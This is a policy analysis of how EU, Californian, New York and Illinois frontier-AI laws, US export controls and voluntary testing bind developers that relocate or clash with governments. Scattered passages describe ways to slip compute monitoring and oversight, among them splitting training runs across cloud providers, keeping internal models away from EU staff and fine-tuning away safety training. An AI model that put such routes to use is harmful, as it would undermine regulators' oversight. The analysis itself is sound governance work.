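The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation two years before it took effect in 2018, so companies had plenty of notice. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, nevertheless found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the regulation took effect and that launches of new ones fell by half. A predictable rule can therefore badly harm small developers if complying costs enough. Legislators can protect them with a threshold like SB 1047's $100 million.

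*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) argues that industries that can move easily respond more to pollution rules than the average suggests. AI training is unusually mobile, so a rule that applied only where training took place might push new sites abroad. A rule that applied wherever a company sold its model would give the company much less reason to move.

### Strict rules and unpredictable ones

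Companies that threaten to leave often say they want clear rules, but the crypto record suggests that many also want lenient ones. The CLARITY Act, which would settle how American law treats most tokens, was still under negotiation in the Senate in July 2026 (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026, *Senate Negotiates Clarity Act, GENIUS Act Implementation Continues*). So when Jito came back, the law on its products was hardly clearer than in 2023, and the main change was that the SEC had stopped suing.

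The EU is a better comparison, because its crypto law is strict and has published terms. The large exchanges Coinbase and OKX both obtained licences under it. Tether did not apply, because the law requires stablecoin issuers to keep a large part of their reserves in bank deposits. European exchanges stopped offering Tether's main token. The law kept one large company out of a market, but Tether could read the requirement in advance and decide that meeting it would cost too much.

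Legislators can make a rule more predictable without weakening it by publishing the standard, giving notice and setting a deadline for decisions. These steps were the right response to Jito's complaint about unquantifiable risk and Meta's about unpredictable regulators. Tether objected to the reserve requirement itself, and the EU could have satisfied it only by accepting more risk for token holders.

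## How far safety law follows firms that move

Tether could escape Europe's reserve rule only by giving up European exchanges, and most of the new AI safety laws work in a similar way. A developer that moves its headquarters usually still has to obey them, because they also apply based on where its customers are. Lawyers call the fact that brings a company under a law a connecting factor. For a frontier developer, it can be where the company has its seat, where it sells, where its chips run, or the nationality or workplace of its staff.

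### Four laws and what triggers them

The European Union's AI Act binds any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it to keep technical documents ready for inspectors. These duties have applied since August 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation revised the timetable for several of the Act's separate duties on high-risk systems.

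The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so its binding rules for frontier models come from three states. California passed SB 53 first. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

| Law | Models covered | Link to the territory | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest penalty |
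|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Offered in the EU | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | None stated | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
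| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in Illinois | Registration from January 2027, safety plans and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no clause limiting it by location. Read literally, it covers a Paris company that has trained such a model but never sold anything in California. A court would probably not apply the law to that company, because it can hear a case only if the company has some connection to the state.

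New York's lawmakers avoided this problem by writing the required connection to the state into the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this provision could help protect the law from challenges under the dormant commerce clause, which stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states. The Supreme Court made these challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from elsewhere. But that ban applied only to sales in California, and SB 53, the state's AI safety law, has no such limit.

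A developer can also fall outside the state laws without moving. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the state laws' threshold. Those laws also count later fine-tuning, but if a model stays below that threshold, its developer need not produce a transparency report for it or report incidents involving it. The EU's extra duties start at 10²⁵ operations, so they probably cover more of these models.

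California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A developer with Pentagon contracts could therefore have fewer obligations under the law than one the Pentagon had excluded from contracting.

### One developer, four places

Suppose a developer keeps its headquarters in San Francisco, trains its newest model in Abu Dhabi using more than 10²⁶ operations, sells access in Europe and across the United States, and moves half of its 200 safety staff to London. The developer earns $50 billion a year, 15% of it in the EU. The table shows how the four AI laws would apply once all are in force.

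| Law | What still ties the developer to it | Who can inspect | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European customers | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | European Commission: up to $1.5 billion, or an order to withdraw the model |
| California SB 53 | The company itself | Nobody routinely; the state's emergency office receives reports | State attorney general |
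| New York RAISE Act | New York customers | Nobody routinely; a new state office receives reports and can ask for more | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois customers | An independent auditor, whom the developer hires | State attorney general |
| US export law | Seat, chips and foreign staff | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, or federal prosecutors |
| Emirati law | The data centre | Local officials, who control the ground it stands on | Emirati government, which could close the site |
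| British law | London staff | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody, for frontier safety as such |

All four AI laws still apply to the developer. Europe's is by far the strongest because its maximum fine equals a fifth of the developer's yearly sales in the EU. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which the developer earns in about ten minutes, but the state can seek a penalty for each violation and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity.

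The move makes evidence harder to collect. California's attorney general can punish a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but has to prove that it was misleading, and some of the evidence may now be in training logs in Abu Dhabi. American courts generally order a company to produce documents it controls wherever they are, so California can generally still obtain those logs while the company's headquarters is in San Francisco. If the headquarters had moved too, California would need help from the Emirati authorities.

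The Illinois auditor is the only outsider with a right under any of the state laws to see the unredacted safety documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer forbid the auditor to copy material or take notes, and require the auditor to read it in person. In this example that could mean visits to three countries. The state then receives a redacted report. No other state requires such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

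The 100 people who moved to London probably lost a whistleblower protection. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but American courts usually presume that a state's labour laws cover only work done in that state. British employment law protects people who report dangers to health and safety, but staff in London would have no frontier AI statute whose breach they could report and no AI regulator to report it to.

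Officials may not be able to share what they learn with other countries, either. The California and Illinois laws let officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to their own state's legislature and agencies, but neither mentions foreign governments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets officials send reports to "other governmental entities at their discretion". The EU would learn of a serious incident directly because its AI Act requires firms to report one, but Britain, where half the safety staff work, would have no right to be told.

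### Models that never reach a market

Europe has power over this developer because of its customers there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide because doing so costs less than running two versions of a product. Bradford argues that the effect is strongest when the market is too large to abandon and the rule targets consumers, who can't easily leave, rather than capital, which can.

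Safety testing fits this account well. A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, so a test it runs for EU regulators also helps it assess the risk to users in Brazil. Release dates fit less well, since companies have delayed products in Europe for months while selling them elsewhere.

Market-based law has much less control over a model used only inside the company that built it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and the evaluator METR estimated in 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites both figures and explains that developers increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones, so the risk can arise before there are any customers to protect.

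Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers a company's internal use of its own models, but thinks the exceptions are narrow. The main argument for coverage comes from recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system to use. An internal coding agent is a model combined with tools and permissions, so most serious internal use would qualify. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

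The same recital also supports the other side, because it leaves out models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads that exemption narrowly, since a company rarely builds a general-purpose model for science alone. The dispute over models depends largely on how much weight a court gives the preamble. A court can use the preamble to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, and the main article on scope mentions models only when a provider places them on the market.

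Even on the broad reading, the Act applies only if there is some link with Europe. An engineer in Munich who uses an internal agent provides that link, even if the model runs in Texas. Colleagues in Paris who use research the agent produced elsewhere could provide another. A developer could cut both links by keeping unreleased models and their output away from its EU offices.

If the developer in the example did so, and only its San Francisco and London staff used the Abu Dhabi model, the AI Act would probably not apply. New York's and Illinois's laws would not either, provided that nobody in those states worked on or with the model. That would leave California's SB 53, which requires the developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The company's most capable model would fall under the law with the smallest fines,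 and in practice that law's reach depends on the company staying in California.

### Chips and cloud services

American export law still applies to a chip after its sale. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the data centre is elsewhere. This rule left a Chinese developer free to rent the same chips in Malaysia from an owner with no Chinese parent.

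In 2026 the US government eased sales of advanced chips to China but tightened the rules on renting them. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that export licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips would be refused, and introduced case-by-case decisions. Exporters must check their customers and guard against remote use by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its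 major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

Older guidance treated rented computing power as a service, not an export. The November rule avoids that limit by attaching the licence requirement to the chip. A chip owner in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi now has to consider who its customers are before it can be sure of keeping its supply of chips.

Leicht argued in March 2026 that Washington could control remote access to American data centres to stop a developer that left the United States from using them. The November rule uses this method against Chinese companies, so officials would need a new rule or a letter to apply it to a developer in Paris, but they would have a precedent.

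These rules decide who may use the chips, but none requires the user to test a model or report an accident. A government could add safety conditions to a licence and ask cloud companies to check that customers meet them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses how well that would work. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work.

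A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, would have required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ in about 12 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but a cloud company would still have only weeks to notice. A customer can also split a run among providers. If each provider raised an alarm at half the threshold, an equal split among three would set off none, though splitting a run makes it slower and harder to manage.

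Ansari finds that European, American and British policy has relied on computing figures that developers report themselves. Meters inside the chips could check those figures, but chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters and about four more years to deploy them widely. The meters would not arrive before the early 2030s, and chips made in China without them would remain outside the system.

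### A data centre under another country's law

A host country can also allow foreign law to apply on its territory. Since 2018 Estonia has kept copies of its state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg with protection similar to an embassy's. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to companies. A foreign government could run a data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use, and an operator could run one under a foreign state's law. A Saudi provider could also host a customer's data under the law of a country of the customer's choice, and Saudi authorities would help enforce orders from that country's courts.

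Such an agreement could solve part of the evidence problem in the example. If the Emirates had one with the United States, an American court could obtain the training logs directly from the operator in Abu Dhabi. The agreement would do less for safety, because these agreements mostly settle who may demand data, not how a developer must test a model, and the United States has no federal safety statute to extend abroad. The Emirates would also still control the power supply and the police, and could end the agreement in a dispute.

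### Tests and promises

Government testers in Britain and the United States see a model before its release only because the developer lets them. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand access, as Ansari notes. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works by agreement. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

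The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the most ambitious of these arrangements. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

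No statute makes the accord binding, and nobody can fine a company for missing the deadline. But officials can put pressure on companies in other ways, and a company that watched the government close a competitor's models in June may not feel free to refuse.

A developer can turn some of these promises into legal duties by writing them into its published safety plan. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own plan, so if the plan promised pre-release tests by the British institute, skipping them would be a violation. But the developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

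The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, like the White House accord, but the AI Act it supports is binding. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. A company that withdrew from the White House accord would have no such duty.

### What a move or a feud changes

| What ties the developer | If the developer moves | If it falls out with its home government |
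|---|---|---|
| Customers (EU AI Act, New York, Illinois) | Little changes while it keeps selling there | The EU's law still applies; a federal law could override the states' |
| Seat (California, in practice) | Enforcement becomes difficult once no office or staff remain | The law still applies unless a federal law overrides it |
| Chips (US export rules) | The rules follow the chips abroad | Officials can tighten them overnight |
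| Staff (whistleblower and export rules) | Protection changes with the workplace | Foreign staff can lose access to their own models |
| Agreement (testing, White House accord) | Either side can walk away | Either side can walk away |

A feud between an AI company and the government could damage voluntary testing even if neither side wanted that. President Trump's February order against Anthropic, if read literally, would have stopped the government's own testers from running Claude. A judge suspended the order, but a court can't force a company and an angry government to keep cooperating.

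In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge US state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. If Congress did so without passing its own safety rules, American developers' binding safety duties would come mainly from EU law.

Export control keeps its force better than the other tools when a firm moves or a feud breaks out. It is also the tool least tied to safety, because officials can use it without a published standard for how safe a model must be.

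### Whether dispersal weakens oversight

Some people worry about dispersal because of the countries that would host developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, and some of the countries courting developers most eagerly are in the Gulf. An engineer who saw something alarming in an Abu Dhabi data centre might reasonably keep quiet. This concern is weaker when only the data centre is abroad, because staff in San Francisco can monitor the training run remotely and remain under American law.

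Governments may also compete for developers by relaxing their rules. Leicht, for example, advises them to match America's liberal copyright and data rules. Among the American states, however, safety law has so far become stricter. New York gave developers 72 hours to report an incident where California had allowed 15 days, and Illinois added audits. Legislators can tighten a law without driving developers away if it covers any developer with customers in the state, because a developer can't escape it by moving its office to the next state.

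Strict rules can also drive activity out of sight. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved software. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. The survey covered workplace bans, not frontier training, so it is better evidence for the general point than for any forecast about developers.

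One argument for dispersal is that more governments would be watching. Suppose one regulator with all the evidence has a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. Three regulators judging independently would have the same chance that at least one noticed it if each had a 33% chance (1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.7). If splitting the evidence left each with only a 20% chance, the combined chance would fall to 49%. In practice, the three would read many of the same company documents and make some of the same mistakes, so having three would help less than these figures suggest. Whether dispersal helps therefore depends heavily on whether regulators can share what they find, and California's and Illinois's laws do not provide for sharing with foreign regulators.

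Dispersal could also make it harder for one government to control a developer, because allied countries that host its data centres would gain the influence that Leicht describes. But that influence works slowly, through negotiation, and would not have kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 running in June, because the order applied to the company wherever its data centres were.

Safety law offers little protection against the control that critics of the Pentagon feared most. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a government forced a developer to drop its limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, regulators could do little under either law, however many countries the developer operated in.

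### What the June shutdown did to foreign trust

The order that closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic on 12 June. Two days later the London law firm Mishcon de Reya told its clients in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that a single government could withdraw a frontier model from every user outside the United States within hours. The firm advised boards to identify where they depend on American technology and to plan for losing a model at 48 hours' notice or less. It said regulators of banks, hospitals and critical infrastructure would ask about this too.

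The order did less practical damage than the alarm about it suggests. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The order's main effect on foreign governments was to show them what Washington could do.

There is little evidence of what they did in response. Britain's science secretary, Liz Kendall, had spoken of "reducing over-dependencies", and the government had announced a £500 million fund for British AI. But Mishcon de Reya could already describe both on 14 June, so they were existing policies that the shutdown made easier to defend, not a reaction to it. The fund is also small, equal to less than 0.2% of Anthropic's future computing leases. Mishcon de Reya thought that no British model could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and that the gap would not close quickly.

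Other governments kept dealing with American developers, as Queensland did over Anthropic's data centre, though Australian officials had many reasons to want the investment that were unrelated to Claude access. Leicht argues that hosting data centres can spare a government the cost of building its own model. But hosting does not secure access, because the June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. A British hospital using Fable 5 from a data centre in Manchester would have lost access along with everyone else.

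The surest protection is a model whose weights a government can download and run itself. The best such model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best American one was about twice as far behind the leading closed models as Kimi was. A government that wants independence from Washington therefore has to accept an older model or rely on a Chinese developer's work.

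Such a switch would also weaken safeguards. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on an OpenAI model, through the service that lets customers adapt it, but OpenAI can close an account or repair the service. Nobody can recall weights that a user has already downloaded. Washington closed the two models because of a flaw in their safeguards. Foreign users who responded by moving to downloaded models would be relying on safeguards that are easier to remove and that the developer can no longer repair.
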